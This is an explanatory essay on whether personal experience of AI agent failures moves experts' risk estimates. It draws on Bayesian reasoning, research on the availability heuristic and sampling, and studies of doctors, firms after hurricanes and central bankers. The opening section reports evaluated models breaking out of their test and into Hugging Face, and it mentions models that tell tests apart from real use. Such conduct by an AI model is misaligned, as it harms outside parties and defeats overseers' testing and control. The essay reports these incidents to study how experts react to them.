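# Do personal experiences with failing AI agents change experts' risk judgments?

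## What does it mean for a failure to change an expert's risk estimate?

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI models it was evaluating had broken into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said on the podcast Invest Like The Best that it was "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally," according to NDTV's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, 1,000+ Tech Staffers Back Slowing AI Development*. This reaction puzzled Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he wrote that Altman had read all the literature, so an event like this should have been "the most bog-standard possible expectation."

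People who build and study AI have long argued about its dangers from theory and, more recently, from experiments. In 2025 and 2026, some of them also watched AI systems delete inboxes, lose databases and escape from test environments. Governments and the public rely on expert estimates when they decide how much caution to demand, so it matters whether such experiences change those estimates, and whether they should. Altman's sentence doesn't answer either question. A person can feel strongly about an event without changing any of their probability estimates.

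### Agents, estimates and evidence

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as running code, sending email or using websites. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, adds that an agent works "with little to no human oversight." *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar definition that also includes making plans and adapting to uncertain outcomes. Without oversight, an agent's mistake can cause losses, such as deleted files, before anyone notices, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until somebody acts on it.

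Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A risk estimate states only the probability, for a defined harm by a defined date, so "I am more worried than I was last year" does not count as one. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a risk estimate in September 2026 when he put the odds of human extinction from AI within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

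Much of the public discussion uses a looser figure, p(doom), an informal term for someone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists values from 10–20% for the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It explains that these values are hard to compare because many experts give no time frame and "doom" may mean either extinction or a permanent loss of power over the future. The values also depend heavily on assumptions about how AI will develop and how institutions will respond.

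One person's figure can vary widely depending on the question. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, appears on that list at 46%, but that was the probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Christiano's figure for extinction was about 20%. Hinton's 10–20% takes other people's views into account, and without that adjustment Hinton's estimate was above 50%. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave 50% assuming that somebody builds superintelligence. Anyone comparing an expert's p(doom) before and after a failure therefore has to check that the expert was answering the same question both times.

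Group averages also obscure differences between experts. When the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2023 about the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years, the mean answer was 14.4% and the median 5%, because a minority of high answers pulled the mean up. A round figure may also express little precision. Axios suggests that inside an AI laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

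A base rate is how often an outcome occurs across all comparable cases. For a coding agent, it might be the share of sessions in which the agent destroyed data, out of all sessions where it had access to a live database. One reported disaster adds to the count of failures but leaves the total number of sessions unknown. Systematic evidence comes from a method that counts successes as well as failures, such as a trial, an evaluation or an incident rate.

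Bengio and colleagues conclude that for most AI risks, systematic data on how common and how severe the harms are remains limited. An expert who wants to rely on statistics rather than personal experience may therefore find few. Bengio and colleagues also warn that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk, partly because models have become more likely to distinguish tests from actual use.

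Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They are a useful comparison group because they can follow the same news as AI experts but seldom run the systems that fail.

### Four degrees of exposure

Experts can meet the same failure at very different distances:

1. The expert suffers the loss. An agent deletes the expert's own files, or breaks into the expert's own servers, as happened to the staff of Hugging Face.
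2. The expert's company built or ran the system, and the damage may fall on someone else. This was Altman's position.
3. The expert studies the records directly, reading the logs of what the agent did.
4. The expert reads or hears about the failure in the news.

The first three are firsthand failures, and the fourth is reported. Reading the records belongs with losing one's own data because it differs greatly from reading the news. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, points out that an incident with an older AI system may consist of a single input and a single output. An agent's incident unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and interactions with its surroundings. A headline usually gives only the end of that sequence. Someone with the log may be able to see whether the agent misread an instruction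 or understood it and worked around it, which would support quite different expectations about the next agent.

How close people were to the damage is a poor guide to how much they know about the failure. A chief executive may have had only a briefing, while an outside investigator who lost nothing has read the full log and knows far more. People close to a failure often learn more details and also feel more emotion, which makes it hard to tell which changed their minds. They can also have interests to protect. Astral Codex Ten notes that OpenAI and Hugging Face each had reasons to put their own spin on the break-in, so what the people closest to a failure say in public is not a reliable record of what they concluded from it.

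### Feeling, stated probability and conduct

Altman's word "viscerally" describes a feeling, though Alexander added in a footnote that Altman might equally have been performing, having noticed that this was a good moment to show concern. A feeling is different from a stated probability, which Altman did not give with the remark. Both are different from conduct, which includes whether the expert keeps giving agents access to email, restricts their permissions, halts a project, signs an open letter or resigns. OpenAI did pause some training after the break-in, according to Altman.

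Conduct is not necessarily better evidence of an expert's risk estimate than the other two, because it also depends on what the expert thinks an action would achieve. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) observes that Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI had all mentioned estimates of roughly 10–25%, and that all three still kept their companies on a path of "unabated AI development." They may not have believed their own estimates. But Alexander guesses that removing any single company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, and an executive who shares that guess could double their risk estimate and keep working without contradicting themselves.

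Behavior can also change without a change in the risk estimate. A programmer who loses a folder to an agent may start making backups that evening. Backups take little effort and were probably worth making at whatever probability the programmer already held, so the loss may only have prompted the programmer to act. An observer can therefore infer little from the new habit about whether the estimate changed.

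### Which risk the failure bears on

Bengio and colleagues treat reliability problems and loss of control separately, and define a loss-of-control scenario as one where AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control." An agent that wipes a folder by mistake is a reliability problem. The Hugging Face break-in falls between the two, because the models went well outside the test they were meant to be solving, but OpenAI later deactivated the research prototype that had taken part.

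An AI agent will almost certainly delete someone's files in the coming year, so another such case can only inform an expert's estimate of how often this happens. Human extinction has no past cases to count, so a failure can change an expert's estimate of that risk only by changing an intermediate belief, for instance that present training methods produce systems that work around restrictions, or that companies notice such behaviour too late. An expert who already held those beliefs, or who considers them irrelevant to extinction, has little reason to revise the estimate.

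Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Experts in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation. Across the whole sample, 35% agreed with the statement about switching AIs off, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated.

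A failure that made someone less confident that AI can be switched off might therefore also change that person's view of catastrophic risk, or it might not. Field's correlations compare different people at one moment, so they cannot show that changing one of a person's beliefs changes a related one. The percentages are also rough, because about 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted answered.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

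Probability theory has a rule for how much a piece of evidence should move a belief. Its simplest version uses odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

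Suppose a railway line has a signal fault on one day in ten, so the odds of a fault are 1 to 9. The 8:05 train runs late on 80% of days with a fault and 20% of days without one, so the likelihood ratio of a late train is 80/20, or 4. A passenger who finds the 8:05 late should multiply the odds by 4, to 4 to 9. This raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 4/13, or about 31%.

If the 8:05 ran late almost every morning, whether or not there was a fault, the ratio would be close to 1 and a late train would hardly change the odds of a fault. Alexander is puzzled for the same reason, since someone who fully expected agents to break out sooner or later should hardly change their estimate when one does. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, so a failure can also lower an expert's risk estimate, for example when the expert had expected something worse by now.

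The rule does not take into account who suffered. A passenger who misses a job interview and one who checks the departures board from bed have the same evidence of a signal fault, so they should assign it the same odds. Their odds should differ only if one of them learned more, perhaps from a driver's announcement about the signals.

How an expert learns of a failure affects how strong the evidence is. Someone who hears about a train line only through passengers' complaints will hear of late trains whether faults are common or rare, so each complaint is weak evidence that faults are common. News of agent failures reaches experts through a similar filter. An expert who uses an agent every day also sees the sessions in which nothing went wrong, and can therefore estimate, from a small sample, how often the agent fails.

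### The two questions

Does firsthand failure move experts' risk estimates more than systematic evidence does? And should it?

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a failure changes an expert's risk estimate. Dividing the expert's odds after the failure by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio the expert in effect applied. An expert who goes from 10% to 20% has moved from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 1 to 4, and so has treated the failure as 2.25 times as probable if the feared outcome is coming as if it is not. Comparing these ratios in two similar groups of experts would settle whether personal experience carries more weight than systematic evidence. One group would experience a failure, and the other would receive systematic evidence that is equally informative about the same risk. Both groups would estimate the probability of the same harm by the same date, before and after.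 Consistently larger ratios in the first group would show that experience carries more weight.

Field's survey used part of this design. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read one of four passages chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. One passage, a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk, served as a baseline. A direct test of whether experiencing a failure changes risk estimates would ask for probabilities instead of agreement. It would have an agent ruin some participants' work in a staged task and give other participants a table of failure rates.

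Failures outside a laboratory do not happen to people at random. The people who give agents the most access have the most to lose, and they probably trusted agents more to begin with. Agents also become more capable while experts are changing their minds, which makes the effect of a failure harder to isolate. A breakout is evidence of both skill and disobedience, so an expert whose estimate rises afterwards may be responding to either.

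Even a clear finding that experience weighs more would not answer the second question. Experts who change their risk estimates a lot after a firsthand failure may be overweighting one vivid case. Or they may have paid too little attention to the arguments and statistics beforehand, so that the failure moved their estimates closer to where they should already have been. Telling these apart requires at least a rough independent estimate of the failure's likelihood ratio.

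## Why might a failure one has lived through weigh more than a statistic?

Under Bayes' rule, an expert who loses files to an agent and an expert who learns exactly the same facts from a log should revise their risk estimates by the same amount. Psychologists have found several reasons to expect that they won't, most of which would make a firsthand failure count for more than it should. But studies have repeatedly found that people who learn about a risk from their own experience often give rare disasters too little weight.

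### Ease of recall

Few people keep a tally of their sessions with an agent, so someone who wants to know how often agents go wrong will probably try to remember times when one did. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, named this shortcut the availability heuristic. People who use it judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to remember than uncommon ones, but it misleads when something other than frequency makes an example memorable.

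One of their experiments used recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 participants who judged whether a list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the more famous names. Other participants wrote down the names they could remember, recalling on average 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

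In another experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But it is much easier to think of words by their first letter, and 105 participants judged the first position more common for most of the letters. The median guess was that each letter came first twice as often as third. Tversky and Kahneman paid people for accuracy in a variant of the experiment, and this made no difference.

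A deleted inbox, like a famous name, is easy to remember. An expert who has lost an inbox to an agent and had two hundred uneventful sessions will recall the loss immediately and hardly any of the other sessions. Tversky and Kahneman similarly imagined a clinician who easily remembers the patients who attempted suicide but not the many depressed patients who never did. They knew of no reason to think that stockbrokers or research psychologists would be "less susceptible to biases," although they did not test either group.

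An event can be available, or easy to bring to mind, even if it did not happen to you. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a film about an accidental nuclear war can make one seem more likely, so a reported failure with good screenshots might affect risk judgments as much as a firsthand one. The effect may also fade. They write that passing an overturned car raises the felt probability of an accident only temporarily. An expert may therefore estimate risk differently in the week after a failure than a year later.

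A memorable failure can also limit what people worry about. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study of flood plains by Robert Kates, who found that managers seemed to think they should worry only about losses up to the size of those from recent floods. Similarly, an expert who has lost a folder to an AI agent might worry more about lost folders but no more than before about larger losses.

### Fear and the size of the odds

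Availability affects how frequent people believe a harm is, but fear can change what they do even when that belief stays the same. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reviewed evidence that people assess how likely and how bad an outcome is while also feeling worry, fear or dread about it. The assessment and the feeling usually agree, but when they differ, the feeling often determines behavior. Such feelings depend much more on how vividly people can picture a harm, and on whether they have been through it, than on its probability.

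In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, which the review describes, participants said how much they would pay to avoid a bad outcome with a stated probability. They would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a brief but painful electric shock, they would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. Those who offered $7 were mostly paying to avoid the thought of a shock, which is about as unpleasant at 1% as at 99%. They had not misjudged the chance, because they had been told the odds.

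People who have been through a flood or an earthquake, or who know someone who has, are much more likely to buy insurance against these disasters. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found in 1978 that this effect remained after they controlled for how likely people thought a future disaster was. So of two homeowners with the same risk estimate, the one who had experienced a flood was more likely to be insured. Similarly, an engineer who cuts off an agent's database access after a bad week could be reacting to the experience without thinking another failure has become more likely.

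Experience does not always make people more careful. Loewenstein and colleagues cite work by Neil Weinstein in which experiencing a hazard sometimes left people feeling that they had little control over it, and they then took fewer precautions.

Feelings can also change the estimate a person gives. In a study by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, people who read sad newspaper articles then gave higher risk estimates for a range of causes of death, including floods and disease, than people who read happy ones. An expert who is upset about a lost database might give a higher estimate for an AI risk that has little to do with databases. But the participants had only read about other people's troubles, so reports of failures could have this effect too.

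One explanation is that people often judge the risk of something by their general impression of it. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) use "affect" to mean the specific quality of goodness or badness that a person attaches to something, consciously or not. People who rely on the affect heuristic use this impression instead of separately weighing risks and benefits.

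In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) noted that risks and benefits probably go together in the real world, because society tends to ban things that are dangerous and useless. Yet people tend to see riskier things as less beneficial. In one of two tests of whether a single impression shapes both judgments, the researchers asked 54 students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as pesticides and cars, and gave about half of the students only about five seconds per rating. Across participants, the average correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. The students seemed to rely more on a single impression when they had less time to think.

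In the other experiment, students read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. One text described the good safety record of nuclear power and did not mention its benefits. The average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and the average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Across all the texts, the rating that a text was meant to change moved in the intended direction in only half of the attempts. In those cases, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

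If an expert's risk estimate rises after an agent fails, and the expert also starts to think agents are less useful for unrelated tasks, then general dislike of agents may explain part of the increase.

### A striking case beside a base rate

People can neglect a statistic even when they have it in front of them. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes another experiment, in which participants read descriptions of individuals and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some participants learned that the descriptions came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers.

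A given description has the same likelihood ratio in both conditions, so under Bayes' rule only the prior odds should change the answers. Those odds are 70/30 in one condition and 30/70 in the other. Participants who were told that engineers were in the majority should therefore have given odds about 5.44 times as high that a person was an engineer, but the two groups gave essentially the same probabilities.

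Suppose two experts read the same alarming log, but one knows that agents of this kind fail in 1% of sessions and the other knows that a different kind fails in 10%. If they reason as the participants did, they will make about the same prediction for the next session. But the participants only read about the engineers and lawyers, so the experiment shows that a specific case can lead people to neglect a base rate, without testing whether a firsthand case has a stronger effect than a reported one.

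### What people learn by sampling

Striking cases affect judgment, but so does uneventful experience, which is most of an expert's experience with agents. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who had to discover them.

In one experiment, 100 students chose between pairs of options with small real payoffs. Half read a description of each option. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's option. They could click as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted.

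In one problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled. Over six such problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. All six differences were in the direction expected if the samplers gave rare outcomes too little weight, and five were statistically significant.

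People who read the odds tend to choose as if rare events were more probable than they are, while people who learn the odds by sampling outcomes tend to choose as if rare events were less probable than they are. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap. Hertwig and colleagues mention earlier research in which doctors properly used base rates they had learned in practice but not base rates they were given as numbers, so learning from experience is not always worse.

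Much of the gap comes from luck. The typical student clicked about 15 times per problem, across both buttons, and 78% of samplers saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. The groups are small, but seeing the loss seems to have brought students close to the choices of those who had read the odds (46% took the gamble, against 36%), without making them more cautious than that group.

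Outcomes from the second half of a student's clicks also predicted more of the final choices (75%) than those from the first half (59%). A rare event has usually not happened lately, so people who rely on recent experience will tend to underrate it.

Later research confirmed the gap but found it smaller. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points on the most common measure and 13.4 on another. It was about 20 points when one option was safe, as in the problem above, and much smaller or almost absent when both were risky. Choosing between letting an agent work on live data and doing the job by hand is more like the choice with a safe option.

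Wulff and colleagues concluded that small samples are the largest cause of the gap. In 36% of trials where people chose how long to sample, at least one possible outcome never came up. But small samples don't explain the whole gap. Experiments that reduced or removed this sampling error, for example by making everyone take 100 draws, still found an average gap of 14.8 points, with results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. The mix of problems was different, so comparing this average with the overall one would not show what share of the gap small samples explain. When Wulff and colleagues looked only at trials in which people happened to see outcomes at close to their true frequencies, the gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data.

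Researchers disagree about what causes the part of the description-experience gap that sampling error doesn't explain. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events beyond what sampling error would produce. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, found across two reanalyses and three new experiments that the gap reversed once they controlled for biased samples. When Wulff and colleagues tallied 32 analyses of how people weight the frequencies they have sampled, 12 reported underweighting and 14 reported overweighting. It is well established that people with little experience of a risk often haven't encountered its rare outcomes, but it is unclear how much weight they give to those they have encountered.

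These experiments are also very different from having a database destroyed. *The future of decisions from experience* (Olschewski et al., 2023) points out that most of them use a simplified task in which people choose between two options after seeing samples of numbers. In the 2004 study, a point was worth two cents, so the 32-point loss came to 64 cents, too little to frighten anyone or be remembered for years. The sampling experiments therefore leave out memorability and fear, the two things that would make a real failure weigh more.

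### A thousand experts with the same agent

The two bodies of research seem to contradict each other, but both can be right about different people. Suppose an agent fails badly in 1% of its runs, and 1,000 experts each do 50 runs with it. The chance that any one expert sees no failure is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.605. The experts' experiences would then look roughly like this:

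| Failures seen in 50 runs | Number of experts (rounded) | Failure rate in the expert's own runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 605 | 0% |
| 1 | 306 | 2% |
| 2 | 76 | 4% |
| 3 or more | 14 | 6% or more |

Suppose 1,000 experts each watch 50 runs of an agent that fails 1% of the time. None of them can see the true rate, because 1% of 50 runs is half a failure. About 605 see no failures, and the other 395 see a failure rate at least twice the true one. Experience alone therefore makes some experts complacent and others alarmed, before memory or emotion has any effect. If the experts pooled their logs, they would have about 500 failures in 50,000 runs, or about 1%.

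The split is more extreme for rarer failures. If the agent failed in 0.1% of runs, about 951 experts would see no failures, and the remaining 49 would see a failure rate at least twenty times the true one. More experience helps, since with a 1% failure rate and 500 runs each, only about 7 of the 1,000 experts would see no failures.

A careful expert would not treat 50 clean runs as proof that an agent is safe, because even if the agent failed in 2% of runs, 364 of the 1,000 experts would still see no failures. But availability and fear would tend to widen the gap in risk judgments between the 395 experts who saw a failure and the 605 who didn't, because the 395 have a vivid memory to go with their inflated failure rate.

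Using an agent and seeing it fail can therefore have opposite effects on experts' risk estimates. In this example, most experts would underestimate the agent's failure rate after using it, while the minority who saw it fail would overestimate the rate. A study of only those experts who had experienced a failure would miss the first group.

### Stopping after a bad outcome

In the example, every expert completes all 50 runs, but in practice some people would stop using the agent as soon as it destroyed something. Denrell and March (2001) called the consequence the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one, or on a cold one.

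Denrell and March offered learning from experience, rather than natural caution, as an explanation for why people avoid risk. People who learn from experience repeat what has gone well and drop what has gone badly. If a good option turns out badly at the start, they drop it and never collect the evidence that would correct their impression. They keep using a bad option that starts well, so they eventually learn that it is bad. Pessimistic mistakes therefore last longer than optimistic ones, even if the person has no particular dislike of risk.

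Among the same 1,000 experts, the 395 who saw at least one failure in their 50 runs saw an average failure rate of about 2.5%. If they all carried on to 500 runs, their average would fall to about 1.2%, because their later runs would fail at the usual 1%. If they instead stopped at their first failure, they would never see those later runs, and their average would also be higher to begin with. About 96 of the 1,000 would meet their first failure within ten runs and stop with an observed failure rate of 10% or more.

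Meanwhile, the 605 people who had seen no failures would keep using the agent, and about 239 of them would see one in another 50 runs. At any given time, the remaining users would be those who had not yet seen it fail. Surveying only current users would therefore make the agent look more reliable than it is, while surveying only former users would make it look less reliable.

Denrell has since used the same mechanism to explain discrimination and in-group bias, where people avoid those who made a bad first impression and so never learn that the impression was wrong. Developers also keep changing their agents, so someone who abandoned one after a disaster in 2025 has no personal experience of how its successors behave.

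The hot stove effect is strongest for people who learn only from their own use. An expert who stops using an agent but keeps reading evaluation results or colleagues' logs still gets evidence that could correct a mistaken estimate. Stopping may also be the right decision. If one more failure could wipe out a company's records, a more accurate estimate of the failure rate may not be worth the risk of running the agent more.

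## Do experts in other fields overreact to their own bad outcomes?

Most of the experiments described so far tested students who had little to lose. Professionals have training, real stakes and published statistics, so a single bad case might move them less. Researchers have tested this with doctors, company managers, central bankers and NASA staff. In each field, a professional who changed course after a bad outcome may have learned something real from it, and researchers have to rule that out before calling the change an overreaction.

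### Doctors after a complication

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can let blood clots form, travel to the brain and cause a stroke. The drug warfarin makes these strokes less likely but can cause serious bleeding. In *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) used health records from Ontario to study how a bleed in a patient prescribed warfarin, or a stroke in a patient not prescribed it, affected the way doctors treated their other patients.

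One study identified 530 doctors who had a patient with atrial fibrillation admitted to hospital with a bleed while taking warfarin, and who saw other patients with the condition both in the three months before the admission and in the three months after. It compared each doctor's last patient before the bleed with the first patient after it. Of the earlier patients, 48.5% received warfarin, compared with 41.9% of the later ones. Among 704 doctors who had a patient suffer a stroke while not taking warfarin, the share of patients receiving the drug changed little, from 36.9% before the stroke to 35.9% after.

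Choudhry and colleagues repeated the comparison for patients the same doctors treated later in the year. The table shows the odds of receiving warfarin after the event divided by the odds before it, adjusted for the patients' risk factors. A value of 1 means no change, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Days after the event | After a bleed on warfarin | After a stroke without warfarin |
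|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.79 (0.62–1.00) | 0.95 (0.75–1.19) |
| 91–180 | 0.60 (0.46–0.79) | 1.05 (0.82–1.34) |
| 181–270 | 0.61 (0.46–0.81) | 1.22 (0.96–1.55) |
| 271–360 | 0.72 (0.54–0.97) | 1.23 (0.96–1.58) |

The effect of a bleed was largest three to nine months later, when it amounted to a fall from about 48% of patients receiving warfarin to about 36%. It was still present when follow-up ended almost a year after the bleed. The smaller effect in the first 90 days may be due to doctors who had not yet heard about the bleed.

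One bleed probably didn't teach a doctor enough to justify this. If a doctor believes that 3% of patients on warfarin have a serious bleed, because 60 of 2,000 patients in trials did, one more bleed makes it 61 of 2,001, which is still about 3%. A doctor who ignored the trials and relied on 100 patients of their own, three of whom had bled, would go from 3% to about 4% after one more bleed. More than 90% of the patients in the study were at high risk of stroke according to the guidelines of the time, so a change of that size would probably not have made warfarin's risks outweigh its benefits for many of them.

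The doctors prescribed ACE inhibitors, which treat high blood pressure and heart failure, about as often as before, so they had not turned against drugs in general either. But the records can't rule out that a bleed may have revealed a problem in the doctor's own practice, such as patients missing their blood tests, which would be a good reason to prescribe less warfarin.

If doctors were simply learning from outcomes, a stroke in an untreated patient should have made them prescribe warfarin more often. Choudhry and colleagues suggest that doctors feel more regret about harm from a drug they gave than about harm from withholding one. A doctor who feels this way might avoid warfarin without believing that bleeds had become more likely. However, the contrast between bleeds and strokes is less certain than it looks, because the study could easily have missed a rise of less than 30% in the odds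 of prescribing after a stroke. The last two estimates in the table lean toward a rise.

An engineer whose agent destroys a database is like the doctor whose patient bled. Refusing to use agents also has downsides, such as bugs that nobody finds, but these may influence engineers as little as the strokes influenced doctors.

Obstetricians also seem to react to their last case. Health economist Manasvini Singh studied more than 86,000 deliveries by 231 doctors and published the results in *Science* in 2021. The records covered 21 years at two academic hospitals, Singh writes in The Conversation's *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*. When a delivery had complications, the doctor was more likely to switch between vaginal and cesarean delivery for the next patient. After a cesarean with complications, for instance, the next patient was 3.4% more likely to have a vaginal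 delivery. Patient Safety Solutions describes this as a "win-stay/lose-shift" heuristic, in which people repeat what worked last time and switch after a failure.

Quartz's *Previous deliveries influence a doctor's choice of a C-section* called the effect clear but marginal. Singh suggested to Quartz that every doctor has a personal threshold for performing a cesarean, and that a complication in a vaginal delivery might lower it slightly. The comparison is between one patient and the next, so it measures an immediate reaction rather than a lasting change in practice.

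The doctors in Singh's data averaged about 370 deliveries each, so one more could rarely have taught them much about which method is safer. Complications during a cesarean made a vaginal delivery more likely the next time. A bad night on the ward wouldn't explain that, though it might cause several complications in a row and lead to more cesareans without any doctor reacting to the previous case. Singh also says, in a UMass Amherst release, that switching methods after a complication has no guaranteed benefits.

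### Companies that a hurricane missed

Hurricanes allow a better test of the learning explanation, because their long-run frequency is known and one hurricane gives almost no information about when the next will come. In *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, Dessaint and Matray (2017) studied 11,948 American companies and 15 hurricanes that each caused more than $5 billion in damage. They compared companies headquartered just outside the disaster zone with companies farther away. Companies often keep cash as protection against sudden losses, so they used cash holdings as a sign of how much risk managers perceived.

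In the year after a hurricane, nearby companies increased their cash by an average of 0.84% of total assets, or about $11 million, relative to distant ones. The increase peaked at about $15 million after two to three quarters and was gone after 21 months. Managers of nearby companies also became more likely to mention hurricanes in their regulatory filings, and companies whose managers did so increased their cash about three times as much as the others.

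Dessaint and Matray estimate that a major hurricane costs a company in its path $14 million in market value, and that a nearby company had about a 6% chance of being in the path of one. The expected loss was therefore about $0.8 million. Nearby companies held $15 million of extra cash, but they still owned that cash, so comparing the two figures overstates their mistake. Based on the interest rates in the paper, keeping an extra $11 million for a year would cost only about $0.4 million. Investors still seemed to disapprove, since an extra dollar of cash added 29 cents less to the market value of a nearby company than to that of a distant one.

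The timing is stronger evidence of overreaction. Dessaint and Matray found that a hurricane nearby did not make another more likely over the next two years, so the danger had not changed. Managers also did not keep any of the extra cash permanently, as they should have if the hurricane had alerted them to a danger they had ignored.

A third possibility is that managers knew about hurricanes but were unsure how often they strike. Dessaint and Matray worked out what a manager should do who starts with an estimate of 6% a year and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, which measures the uncertainty around the estimate. When a hurricane strikes, the estimate should rise by the variance (the standard deviation squared) divided by the estimate itself:

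6% + (3%)² / 6% = 7.5%

A year without a hurricane should then lower the estimate only slightly, to about 7.41%. At that pace, undoing half of the increase would take more than eight years without a hurricane, but the companies undid all of theirs in under two years. This pattern fits forgetting, or turning to other worries, much better than it fits learning.

Managers may also have held too little cash before the hurricane. Companies facing a modest hurricane risk did not usually hold more cash than companies facing none, which is consistent with managers ignoring the risk in quiet years. If so, they went from neglecting the risk to overreacting to it, then neglected it again. An expert who dismisses agent failures, panics after one and forgets it within two years would follow the same pattern.

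Dessaint and Matray found no significant change in the sales or investment of companies near the hurricane damage, which suggests that these companies weren't saving cash because of disruption in the region, such as customers in trouble. They also examined how 614 companies that a hurricane had badly hit at some point in the study period responded when one struck elsewhere, on average 444 miles away. The cash of these companies rose by 0.66% of assets, compared with 0.89% for companies near the damage. American companies in earthquake zones likewise increased their cash after violent earthquakes abroad. News of a disaster can therefore prompt a reaction too, at least among people who know they face the same hazard.

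Professional investors show a similar pattern. Alok, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk*, found that fund managers based in a disaster region avoided the stocks of companies there much more than distant managers did. Alok and colleagues concluded that local managers did not have better information than distant ones. The aversion faded with time and distance from the disaster.

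Experience of one hazard may also affect decisions about a broader one. Fich and Xu (2025), in *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?*, examined 357,649 votes by institutional investors on environmental proposals at American companies. Mutual funds became more likely to support such proposals immediately after a hurricane struck the area where they were headquartered, even at companies the hurricane had not affected. This is harder to call an overreaction, because the hurricane may have made fund managers think properly about environmental risks for the first time. Someone whose view of AI in general changes after an agent deletes a folder could likewise say that the incident made them think properly about AI's risks for the first time.

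### Central bankers and the inflation they lived through

Prescriptions, deliveries and cash holdings are actions, whereas central bankers put their estimates in writing. Members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, forecast inflation with help from the Federal Reserve's professional staff. In *The making of hawks and doves*, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2021) asked whether the inflation members had experienced during their lives affected these forecasts and their votes.

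The study used a simple statistical rule to predict inflation for each member at each meeting, based on inflation since the member's birth, with more weight on recent years. Members at the same meeting get different predictions only if they differ in age. Around 1980, for example, the rule predicted higher inflation for younger members, because the high-inflation 1970s made up more of their lives.

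The 2017 working-paper version covers 7,350 votes between 1951 and 2014. When a member's experience-based forecast was 0.1 percentage points higher, the chance that the member would dissent in favor of tighter policy rose by about 1.2 percentage points, from an average of about 4%. The chance of a dissent in favor of looser policy fell by a similar proportion.

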